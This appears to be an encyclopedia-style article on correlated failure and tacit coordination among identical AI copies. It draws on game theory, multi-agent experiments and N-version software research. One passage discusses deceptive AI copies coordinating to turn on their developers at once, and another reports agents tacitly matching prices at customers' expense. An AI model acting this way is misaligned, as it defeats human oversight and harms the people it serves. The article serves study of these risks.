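# Correlated failure among identical AI copies that coordinate without communicating

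## Identical copies and the two effects of sameness

In AI safety, correlated failure among identical AI copies is the tendency of many running instances of one AI system to go wrong together. Training a large AI model costs a great deal and copying it costs almost nothing, so developers train a model once and run many instances of it. These instances resemble one another far more closely than any two people do. Because of that resemblance, they may be able to act in step without exchanging messages, and a trick that works on one may work on the rest.

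Suppose a hundred copies of one AI each steer a small uncrewed boat. An opponent has jammed the radios, so the boats cannot communicate. The mission succeeds if at least sixty boats gather at the same one of four inlets before morning. Every boat carries the same chart, but its cameras show only the water around it. The opponent has also moved some of the shore lights and anchored dummy vessels in the channels to split the fleet or draw it to the wrong place.

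A hundred human captains in this position would have to guess at one another's habits, but a copy can work out what it would do in another boat's place. Its answer has a good chance of being right because the other boat runs the same software. But if a dummy vessel leads one copy to conclude that the northern inlet is blocked, a second copy that passes the same dummy will probably conclude the same.

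### Policy, copy and context

A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions based on what it has observed. For a neural network, the kind of software behind current AI models, the policy consists of the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the way the system draws its outputs from them. Many models choose their outputs partly at random, so the same policy can produce different actions in the same situation. A *copy* is one of two or more running instances of the same policy.

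A copy's *context* is everything it has seen so far: its instructions, its sensor readings, any messages, and its own earlier steps. When the boats leave harbour, their contexts are almost the same. An hour later, one boat has passed a dummy vessel, another has run into fog, and a third has seen only open water. Copies of one policy have *divergent observations* when they see different parts of the world and so hold different contexts.

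Copies with the same policy can therefore act differently. Two identical thermostats do opposite things if one is in a cold room and the other is in a warm room, and both work as designed.

*Correlated failure* means failures that occur together more often than they would if each copy failed independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the hundred boats has a 10 percent chance of misreading the coast on any night. If the misreadings are independent, about ten boats go astray each night, and the chance that more than half the fleet goes astray is less than one in a trillion trillion. If the misreadings are perfectly correlated, all hundred boats go astray on about one night in ten, and none do on the other nights. The average is ten boats a night in both cases. Someone who tested a single boat, however many times, would measure the same 10 percent error rate and could not tell which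 fleet it came from.

A *monoculture* is a population of systems that share one design and therefore its flaws. The word comes from farming, where one blight can destroy a whole crop of genetically identical plants. The security specialist Dan Geer applied it to computer networks that run the same software everywhere.

### The promise of an organization without friction

Much of the interest in copies comes from the hope, or the fear, that they would avoid the troubles of human organizations. Clausewitz gave the classic account of these troubles in *On War*, where he called them friction. He argued that everything in war is harder to do than it looks on paper because an army is "composed entirely of individuals", each of whom adds some resistance. Even the least important soldier can delay a battalion that is supposed to move together on its commander's order.

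Copies seem to remove that source of trouble. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, made the strongest version of this claim, starting from the economist Mancur Olson's analysis of free-riding. When a benefit reaches every member of a group, even those who did nothing for it, and one member's effort makes no visible difference, each member does best by leaving the work to others. The problem is worst in large groups. Sotala argued that digital minds need not have any self-interest, particularly where many copies exist and losing one hardly threatens the common purpose. Identical minds with one goal system could then cooperate perfectly, without having to catch or punish defectors. They would also misunderstand one another less because, unlike people, they would largely attach the same concepts to the same words.

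This claim applies to minds that designers can shape as they choose. Sotala allowed that uploads (software reproductions of particular human brains) might cooperate no better than people do now. Shulman, in *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, thought that selection might partly shape software minds. Shulman argued that as these minds multiply and interact with their relatives, evolutionary pressures favour "superorganisms", groups whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims, much as social insects do. Shulman expected such groups to be both better at solving global coordination problems and more able to override human values.

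The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applies the idea to business in his 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*. He describes a company in which copies of one AI chief executive replace all the middle managers. The firm has no principal-agent problem among its workers, because none of them pursues goals other than the firm's. It also has almost no miscommunication, because the copies pass their internal representations directly to one another. Patel gave this picture only 25 percent confidence. He also concedes that a firm planning everything internally can drift away from market realities, so it needs profits and losses as an outside check. This check is especially relevant to copies, because when every manager reasons in the same way, a colleague's agreement is poor evidence that the plan is sound.

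These arguments only partly apply to the boats. Sotala's point about language and Patel's about internal representations both concern copies that can communicate, and the boats can't. Copying removes stubborn individuals as a source of Clausewitz's friction, but weather remains. Fog hides the enemy or delays a report, and rain turns a three-hour march into an eight-hour one. Even in a fleet of identical copies, fog gives the boats different observations.

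### The dispute over similar AIs

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that AI systems would coordinate easily, as part of a wider argument about "takeoff", the period when AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Hubinger expected the AIs of that period to be much alike. Training the first advanced system would cost vastly more than running it, so its owner would run many copies, and most other organizations would buy or license a copy instead of training their own. The few that trained competing systems would copy a method that had already worked, because a failed training run is so expensive. Once AI systems helped build their successors, the successors would tend to inherit their properties.

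Hubinger concluded from this that cooperation between such AIs would probably be very easy, since they would have a similar structure and might share nearly all their weights. Disasters in which AIs fail to coordinate or reach a bargain would therefore be unlikely.

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that the same argument would predict coordination among humans, who are structurally very similar to one another but still fail to coordinate and still fight. This objection is weaker for exact copies, because they share every weight, while two people share a general brain structure but differ in their memories, habits of inference and neural connections.

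Shah's other objection holds even for exact copies. Identical systems can come into conflict if they have indexical preferences, which refer to whoever holds them. Suppose every boat is told to "keep your own hull intact". All hundred boats get the same instruction, but each has a different hull to protect. If one has to go first through a channel that may be mined, each boat does best when another goes. Since they all reason alike, they may all hang back. Hubinger accepted that AIs would have some indexical preferences, at least where they served users who had them, but expected copies to manage the resulting conflicts fairly well. Hubinger worried most about bargaining between AIs with good aims and AIs with bad ones, and these would seldom coexist in a world of similar systems.

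Shah also objected that the word "homogeneous" didn't specify what the systems would have in common. Shah guessed that AI systems would share their algorithms but differ in the data used for fine-tuning, the further training that fits a general model to a particular job. On that view, two systems with a common origin could end up with different aims. Hubinger answered that fine-tuning a sufficiently general system mostly points it to a task and leaves its underlying aims unchanged.

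The two did not settle the matter, but Shah's question is the right one to ask of any claim about copies. The boats have the same policy but different contexts. Whether they have the same aims depends on whether their instructions refer to the fleet or to "your own hull". Anyone who argues that they will coordinate, or that they will fail together, has to specify whether the argument relies on policy, context or aims.

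Hubinger's case already included one kind of shared failure, because if the AIs are alike, either all of them are aligned (they pursue what their developers intended) to about the same degree, or none is. Deceptive systems could wait for the best moment and turn on their developers all at once, and Hubinger thought such a coordinated move would be harder to bungle. That is plausible for mishaps that affect copies one at a time, but much less so for an error in the policy they share. If that policy leads one copy to misjudge when to act, every copy that sees the same signs will make the same mistake, whereas a group whose members differed might include one that noticed it.

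### Shared components as a help and a hazard

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) attributes both effects to one cause. Large language models are AI systems trained on large amounts of text, and their initial training is so expensive that many deployed instances share similar or identical learned components. The paper calls this property "foundationality" and describes it as both a blessing and a curse. Designers may be able to use the similarity to help AI agents cooperate, but it may also expose the agents to correlated failures in both capability and safety, because their outputs become more alike.

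The discussion is part of a broader argument that making each agent safe does not ensure that a group of them is safe. Anwar and colleagues had several reasons for this view, including the collective-action problems of game theory, in which agents who each choose well for themselves all end up worse off. The two imaginary fleets provide another reason, because the 10 percent failure rate applies to a single boat, while the danger to the mission depends on whether boats fail at the same time.

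Anwar and colleagues considered making the agents sufficiently different from one another the natural protection against shared failures, but they left open how to do it. Giving each model its own "personality" or set of ethical principles through its instructions might be enough, or it might take fine-tuning that rewards variety. They also listed, as separate research questions, how to use shared components for better cooperation and how to make agents robust to correlated failure. These two goals conflict, because any difference deep enough to stop a second boat from repeating the first boat's mistake may also make the second boat harder for the first to predict.

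Concern about this hazard is no longer unusual. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on guarantees for systems of several AI agents, treats correlated failure among agents on the same base model as a known concern, and a 2025 survey by Hammond and colleagues also lists it. Paul Scharre, who writes on military technology, has warned of a similar risk in fleets of identical autonomous weapons.

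### Same mistake, hostile cause, total loss

The statement "the copies will all fail together" combines three claims: that the copies make the same mistake, that an adversary can cause that mistake, and that the mistake brings down the whole system. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false.

Whether copies make the same mistake depends on their policy and their contexts, and it can happen without an opponent. Suppose this AI mistakes low sun on the water for a sandbank. Every boat facing the sun will then steer around a sandbank that isn't there. Boats facing the other way have the same flaw but don't show it, because nothing in their contexts triggers it.

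To cause the mistake, an adversary has to discover the flaw, produce the condition that triggers it, and expose enough copies to that condition at a useful time. The opponent on the coast cannot move the sun, so a flaw triggered by the sun's position is useless to the opponent even if all hundred boats share it. The opponent can build a dummy vessel, but it fools only the boats that pass close enough to see it.

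Whether the mistake causes the system to fail depends on what the mission requires. If all hundred boats had to arrive, one broken engine would ruin the mission, even without correlated failures or an opponent. The mission actually requires sixty boats at one inlet, so deceiving half the fleet can do more harm than deceiving all of it. Suppose every boat would choose the northern inlet if it looked open and the next one down the coast if it did not. If a deception convinces all hundred copies that the northern inlet is blocked, the entire fleet goes to the next inlet, and the mission succeeds unless the opponent is waiting there. If only fifty are deceived, the fleet splits evenly and the mission fails because neither inlet receives sixty boats.

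## How copies predict one another without communicating

A boat in the jammed fleet can try to predict where another boat is going without communicating, because all the boats run the same policy, π. It first guesses o, everything the other boat has observed, from the chart and what it knows of that boat's position. It then runs π on that guess to predict the other boat's action, π(o). Finally, it chooses an action that fits the prediction. If the boats want to gather, that means heading for the same inlet.

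If the copy knows o exactly, and π always returns the same action for the same context, the prediction can't be wrong, because the other boat runs the same computation. If π chooses partly at random, the copy can predict only the probability of each action. Suppose that in a certain position π picks the northern inlet 70 percent of the time and the next one down the coast 30 percent. Two copies in that position choose the same inlet with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 percent, however well they know their own policy.

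Prediction is also difficult because the other boat is making predictions of its own. Its choice depends on what it expects of the first boat, which depends on what the first boat expects of it, and so on. This regress is not a problem for two copies with the same context, because both reach the same conclusion. Game theorists call reasoning from that fact superrationality. Copies with different contexts need a rule that gives the same answer whichever copy applies it.

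### A rendezvous with imperfect guesses

Suppose two boats succeed if they meet at either of two inlets. Each boat has a camera that shows the northern inlet as open or blocked, but a dummy vessel may make the cameras disagree. Each boat goes where the other would go if the other followed its own camera. If boat A sees the inlet open, boat B sees it blocked, and both know this, then A heads south to join B while B heads north to join A, and they pass each other on the way.

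A better rule is to go north only if both copies see the inlet open, and otherwise to go to the next inlet. Each copy then has to judge what the other sees. Let e be the probability that a copy misjudges this, independently of the other. If both see the inlet open, they meet when both judge correctly or both judge wrongly, which has probability (1 − e)² + e². If only one sees it open, the other goes to the next inlet, so they meet only if the first judges correctly, which has probability 1 − e. If both see it blocked, they always meet.

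| Chance of misjudging the other's view (e) | Both see it open | Views differ | Both see it blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 82% | 90% | 100% |
| 20% | 68% | 80% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The e² term covers the case where both boats make the same misjudgement and still meet, at an inlet neither needed to use. Copies tend to err together, so this case is more common than the table indicates.

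The hundred-boat mission can tolerate more errors because only sixty boats have to arrive. If every camera shows the northern inlet open and each copy has an independent 10 percent chance of misjudging what the rest of the fleet sees, about ninety boats go north and the mission is almost certain to succeed. If that chance rises to 40 percent, the expected number going north falls to sixty, and the chance of success is only slightly better than even.

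Real language models can be much more fragile than this. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two instances of one model clear eight targets from a shared scene, acting simultaneously and without exchanging messages. In one version, a target counted only if both agents chose it in the same step. Agents that simply reasoned about the scene and acted completed 96.7 percent of episodes when both saw the targets listed in the same order, but none when one agent saw the list reversed. Each agent chose the item at the top of its own list, even though the instructions warned that the lists might differ.

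Yuan and colleagues then gave the agents a reasoning procedure in which each derives an order from the scene itself, for example by sorting the targets' names. Success rose to 93.3 percent, even though one agent still received the list in reverse. Like the rule about both cameras, alphabetical order is the same for either agent.

### Matching and dividing labour

Gathering at one inlet is a matching problem, in which copies succeed by choosing the same thing. If the fleet had to watch all four inlets, the boats would have to split up, and being identical would make that harder. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) describes a minimal case in which two identical robots start midway between two charging bays that can each hold one robot. Both robots go to the same bay, whatever strategy they share.

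More intelligence doesn't help, because a better argument for going left would occur to both robots. Two deterministic copies with identical contexts take the same action and get the same result, so their contexts are still identical at the next step. *LoopBench* (2025) tests language-model agents arranged in a ring, where each tries to pick a colour that differs from its neighbours'. It omits deterministic greedy algorithms from its comparisons because they provably fail on such symmetric rings.

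Something has to tell the copies apart, such as a label, a position or a random draw. Yuan and colleagues tested how small a label can be in another version of their task, where a target counted only if exactly one agent chose it. With random sampling off and identical descriptions, the two agents completed 0.7 percent of the episodes. Naming them A0 and A1 raised this to 92.7 percent, and naming them Leader and Follower raised it to 100 percent. All these agents used the procedure that derives an order from the scene, so each could turn its name into a share of the targets. Agents that had the names but not the procedure completed no episodes.

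A difference in position also helps copies divide. Reversing the order, which ruined matching, raised success at dividing from 40.7 to 94.7 percent for the agents that simply reasoned and acted, because they started from opposite ends of the list.

Choosing at random is a poorer substitute. Two copies that draw independently from the same distribution over K targets collide with probability at least 1/K. With eight targets, they pick different ones at most 7/8 of the time. They need at least four steps to clear all eight, with two fewer targets left after each step, so their chance of finishing without a collision is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27 percent. The odds worsen quickly as the number of copies grows. Four boats that each pick one of four inlets at random cover all four 9 percent of the time.

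Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved how much agents can lose by sharing a policy. In their example, n agents earn a reward only if the first half all choose one action and the second half all choose the other. Agents with separate policies can succeed every time, but agents that share one policy and can't tell which half they belong to can do no better than each tossing a fair coin. Their probability of success is then 2/2ⁿ, which is one half for two agents and 1 in 512 for ten.

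Copies that need to choose different options can't reliably do so by predicting each other, because acting on a prediction can make it false. If each of two boats expects the other to take the nearer inlet and so takes the farther one, both end up at the farther one. When Yuan and colleagues had agents predict each other's targets, the predictions were right more than 90 percent of the time in the matching task but only about 30 percent in the dividing task.

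In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar split across thirteen language models playing single-round games. They told each model only that its counterpart ran the same model. They scored the joint result from −1 (worst) to 1 (best), with 0 for the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Copies tended to choose the same action, which helped in games that rewarded matching. In games that rewarded choosing differently, several open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) scored below −0.5.

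One commercial model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored at least 0.86 in the games that rewarded players for choosing differently. Two players using the same strategy can't score that high, so its instances must have had some way to tell themselves apart. They probably used their player numbers, since each trial had a Player 1 and a Player 2.

Success with one partner also carried over poorly to groups. Sinishaw and colleagues tested teams of two or three agents, using only the open-weight models. When the agents had three actions to choose from, nearly all the models fell below the equilibrium in nearly every kind of game. The researchers suggest that each added action multiplies the ways teammates might split up, which makes it harder to form beliefs about the team. A result for two copies is therefore weak evidence about how well copies on a hundred boats would coordinate.

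### Conventions and symmetry

The standard formal description of the boats' problem is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It specifies the agents, the possible states of the world, and the actions and observations open to each agent. It also specifies how the state changes when the agents act, what each agent observes, and what reward the team receives. Each agent i has a policy πⁱ that maps its own history of observations and actions to its next action. The goal is to find the policies that maximize the expected total reward:

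J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

Here rₜ is the team's reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Because the agents share a single reward, a Dec-POMDP leaves out conflicts of interest, such as those that arise when each agent wants to keep its own hull intact. For identical copies, every πⁱ is the same function.

Many such problems contain symmetries, meaning ways to relabel the states, actions and observations that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. Traffic works equally well on the left or the right, provided everyone picks the same side. A convention is an arbitrary choice between equivalent solutions. An agent that trains by self-play, with itself as its partner, settles on some convention. A second training run may settle on a different one, and the two agents then fail when paired, although each does well with a copy of itself.

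Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, looked for a training method whose products could work with partners they had never met. Self-play maximizes J(π¹, π²). Their method, other-play, picks a random symmetry φ for each round of training and applies it to the partner's policy, so that the agent maximizes the average over all symmetries:

E_φ[ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

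A strategy scores well on this measure only if it still works when the partner has broken the symmetry differently. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Nothing distinguishes the nine, so two strangers who aim for them match one time in nine and average about 0.11 points. Two agents trained with other-play both pick the tenth lever and score 0.9 every time. An agent trained with self-play picks one of the nine, scoring 1 point with a copy of itself and usually nothing with a stranger.

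Exact copies don't need the tenth lever. They share whatever arbitrary convention their training produced, so they can choose the same lever as long as the levers look the same to each of them. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, agents that Hu and colleagues trained by self-play averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their training partner and 2.52 with agents from separate runs of the same method. The agents were about equally skilled, so nearly all the difference came from sharing a convention.

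Other-play raised the score with separately trained partners to 15.32, and adding an extra training task raised it to 22.07. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) later varied the other-play code in another cooperative game. Agents trained with different versions of the code scored 4.85 together, while separately trained agents from the same version scored 4.89. So agents can learn to coordinate without communicating even if they aren't copies, at least when their designers know the game's symmetries and agree on a training method.

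Language models with the same weights don't always share a convention. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* with a two-player game. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points, and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. If they have no shared code for the light, her best choice is to remove the wall, which guarantees them 5 points. Two copies that interpret the light the same way could earn all 10.

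When Hayler and colleagues told the models that their partner was an identical instance, coordination got worse. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall in about 75 percent of runs to about 5 percent. In the other runs, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, which gave Bob no information. Gemini 3 Pro had a consistent code, in which "on" meant "cat", and it coordinated with itself but failed with other models.

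The result shows a limit of the mechanism described at the start of this section. Alice's context differs from Bob's, so to predict Bob, the model playing Alice needs to know what it would do in Bob's place. A program that can run its own weights on a guessed context can find this out directly. A language model that only reasons in words about what "I" would do may get it wrong, and learning that its partner is a copy can then make it too confident.

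### Focal points

People often coordinate without having trained together. When asked to name the same number between 1 and 100 as a stranger, many choose 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such options *focal points*. They stand out, so people who cannot communicate each expect the others to choose them. The rules of the game don't favour 50 over 37, but 50 is easier to coordinate on because both players notice the same thing about it.

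Researchers measure this with the *coordination index*, the chance that two randomly chosen players made the same choice. If n players choose among several options and mⱼ of them choose option j, then

CI = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

If sixty of the hundred boats go to one inlet and forty to another, the index is (60 × 59 + 40 × 39) / (100 × 99), or about 0.52. Multiplying by the number of options gives a normalized index, which is about 1 when players choose at random. With four inlets, the sixty-forty split scores 2.06. A fifty-nine to forty-one split scores almost the same but fails the mission, so the index measures agreement without showing whether enough boats agreed for the mission to succeed.

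Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, used this index to compare more than 20 models with people. They took 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham, which had about 50 participants. Each question had three forms, in which respondents simply picked an option, guessed a partner's choice, or tried to coordinate with the partner. The models received the options in several random orders.

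In the main comparison, which pooled seven models from three families, the models agreed more than people did when the instruction was simply to pick. When it was to guess or coordinate, they kept up with people in Amsterdam and clearly trailed them in Nottingham. Pooling only models from one family raised their agreement substantially. The normalized index for two families shows the pattern:

| Questions and instruction | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
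|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Aharon and colleagues still judged people to be ahead on the Nottingham coordination questions, although the Llama models' average is higher there. The "pick" rows are more informative about copies. When asked only to pick, people follow their own tastes and their answers vary, whereas related models tend to give the same answers. An observer could therefore predict much of the models' behaviour even when they have no reason to coordinate.

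On some questions, trying to coordinate did not improve the models' scores. One question asked them to choose between winning champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People who had to coordinate overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33, while the models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly below the 2.80 they scored when they picked without trying to coordinate.

Aharon and colleagues ran two OpenAI models at low, medium and high reasoning effort and found that more reasoning brought no clear gain and sometimes made results worse. The larger model often wrote a long rationale and then defaulted to the first option in a randomly ordered list. Long deliberation can also turn up distinctions that a partner would miss. When asked to pick one of five years, many models preferred 1979 because it was the only prime number, while most people who had to guess a partner's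 choice picked 2000. Hayler and colleagues found more mixed results in the light game, where extra reasoning made some models play more safely and others more likely to imagine a shared code.

The habit of picking the first option has the same weakness as the reversed list. The top item is a good focal point only when the copies see the same list. Boats with the same chart could all choose the first inlet it names, but their cameras may each find a different inlet first.

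### Conformity without an adversary

Focal points can also lead copies to make the same choice when different choices would work better. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents running the same Claude model started at the same time to build a computer game. Each had to name its branch, a separate line of work in the shared code. Eighteen of them chose "mvp-game-loop", although the number of possible names is practically unlimited. Those eighteen alone put the coordination index above 0.35.

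The agents behaved similarly in open-ended work. In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to each create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by following light rays) or a compiler that could compile itself. Although these agents could communicate, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

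Sameness did more harm where the agents' rewards depended on one another. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both betray, the agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which ruined their total reward. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system of limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, 30 times a second. In one run, 2.4 million requests resulted in 117 accepted jobs, about one in 20,000. The agents needed to take turns, but they all tried to go immediately. Random waiting times would have spread the requests out.

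Successful coordination without direct communication can still be unwelcome. Anthropic also had three to eight agents sell goods in a simulated market, each trying to maximize its own profit. Even without a direct channel, they used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny, at customers' expense.

No adversary caused any of these failures. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because their different backgrounds will give them different contexts and they presumably won't all be Claude models. It still expects agents that face the same situation to act far more alike than people would.

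## Why copies of one policy make the same mistakes

Whatever leads copies to the same choice does so whether the choice is right or wrong. If a policy chooses action a with probability pₐ in a given context, two copies that draw independently match with probability Σpₐ², which the coordination index estimates from observed choices. The sum covers every action, so it splits into two parts:

P(match) = Σ pₐ² over right actions + Σ pₐ² over wrong actions

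Suppose the northern inlet is the right choice and the policy picks it 60 percent of the time. If it picks the same wrong inlet the other 40 percent of the time, two copies match with probability 0.36 + 0.16, or 52 percent. If it instead splits that 40 percent evenly between two wrong inlets, the chance of a shared mistake falls from 16 to 8 percent, but the chance of matching also falls, to 44 percent. The policy is equally accurate in both cases, and its copies share fewer mistakes in the second only because they are harder to predict.

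Designers can make copies more predictable by lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's outputs are. Two copies are certain to match only when the policy gives a single action probability 1, and if that action is wrong, every copy makes the same mistake. When only one action is right, copies can match more often and share fewer mistakes only if the policy becomes more likely to choose it.

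### A model of joint failure

Engineers worked on this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program to the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method can be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* why they usually won't, even if the teams never communicate.

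Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. Two versions chosen independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that the system meets in use gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The average failure rate is E[θ], so independent failures would produce a joint failure rate of E[θ]². The actual joint rate exceeds this by the variance of θ, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. Neither coin affects the other, but because they are tossed under the same condition, both land tails 26 percent of the time instead of 25.

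A policy errs in context x with probability θ(x). If the policy is deterministic, θ(x) is always 0 or 1, so θ(x)², the chance that two copies both err in x, equals θ(x). Two copies with the same context therefore fail together exactly as often as a single copy fails.

The table shows ten copies that share a context and have an average failure rate of 1 percent. In the middle column, the policy fails half the time in 2 percent of contexts and never in the others.

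| Event | Independent errors | Errs half the time in 2% of contexts | Deterministic policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two given copies both fail | 0.01% | 0.5% | 1% |
| At least one of ten fails | 9.6% | 2% | 1% |
| Six or more fail | 1 in 5 billion | 0.75% | 1% |
| All ten fail | 1 in 10²⁰ | 0.002% | 1% |

Identical copies all fail on the same few occasions. This makes them the safest choice when a single failure would ruin the mission, and the worst choice when the mission could succeed despite a few failures but not many.

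These figures assume that all ten copies see the same thing. If one copy has context x and another has context y, they fail together with probability E[θ]² + Cov(θ(x), θ(y)). The covariance is larger when the two copies tend to face hard contexts together. If their contexts are unrelated, it is zero, and even deterministic copies fail independently. Boats in different waters are therefore somewhat less likely to fail together, but they lose this protection when fog, low sun or an adversary's exploit affects them all at once.

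Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how much extra versions would improve a majority vote. In one hypothetical example, the average version failed on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input caused more than a tenth of the versions to fail. A majority vote of five versions cut the failure rate by a factor of about 100, compared with more than 100,000 if the versions had failed independently. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion took seventeen versions, rather than the five needed under independence.

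Some inputs may cause more than half of the versions to fail. Adding versions to the vote then makes the majority more likely to be wrong on those inputs. In one example, the vote was most reliable with seven versions and got slightly worse with more.

In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that use different development methods, and showed that using different methods makes joint failure less likely. With two methods, the variance term becomes a covariance, which can be negative if one method does well where the other does badly. Copies of one deterministic policy cannot get this benefit while they share a context.

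### The Knight and Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of independence, which used 27 programs written by students at two American universities. Each student wrote a Pascal program that read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

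Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. Others checked whether three points lay on a line by testing for only one of the two angles that would show it. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the students' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, and found no fault in the specification. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the task were hardest.

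The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped propose N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the experiment tested casual classroom programming. They said it imposed no development standards, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They also said that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and that their own experiments had found few identical ones.

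In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that published failure rates, and that none of the UCLA experiments had tested for independence. They also objected to counting identical faults, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and a vote depends on what the programs output. Their best evidence was a later experiment led by NASA, which used 20 programs and a stricter development process and also led to the rejection of independence. John Kelly, one of the critics, was on the NASA experiment's team.

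The critics were right that one small problem could not settle how well the method works in general, and Knight and Leveson had said so in their original paper. Voting still helped even though the programs did not fail independently. Groups of three failed on about 0.004 percent of cases, compared with 0.07 percent for single programs. The danger was in calculating a system's reliability as if its parts failed independently. Butler and Finelli added in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical systems need.

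Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined 23 models with five agent systems and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common mistake was to compute the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

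Voting helped here too, but less than the averages suggest. Groups of three failed on 131 cases on average, compared with 387 for single programs. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and without it the single-program average falls to about 173. A vote easily overrules one bad program, but it can't correct a fault that two of its three members share, and the worst groups still failed on 419 cases.

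Voting among programs helps less when they all come from the same model. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to 224 programming problems from twelve models. Voting among five programs achieved 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but only 24 percent when all five came from the same model. The programs most often failed together on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size.

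### What a group of copies is worth

The correlation ρ between two copies' errors is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. If each copy has failure rate p, the Eckhardt and Lee model gives ρ = Var(θ) / [p(1 − p)]. Among N such copies, the fraction that fails varies from one occasion to the next, and *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives its variance as

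p(1 − p) / N × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

For n independent agents the variance would be p(1 − p) / n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the *effective number of copies*, the number of independent agents that would carry as much information as the group:

N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

As N grows, N_eff approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.3, eight copies are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones, and adding more copies can't raise that above 3.3. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that at 0.1, even a thousand copies are equivalent to about ten independent ones. In the middle column of the table above, ρ is about 0.49, so the ten copies are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones.

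The ceiling exists because a copy can err for two reasons. It may make an unlucky random draw, or its policy may lean the wrong way in that context. The variance of a single copy's errors divides accordingly:

p(1 − p) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ)

E[θ(1 − θ)] is sampling noise. Each copy makes its own random draws, so averaging over N copies divides this term by N. Var(θ) is systematic error, which affects every copy in the same context equally, so adding copies leaves it unchanged. The correlation ρ is Var(θ) divided by the sum of the two terms.

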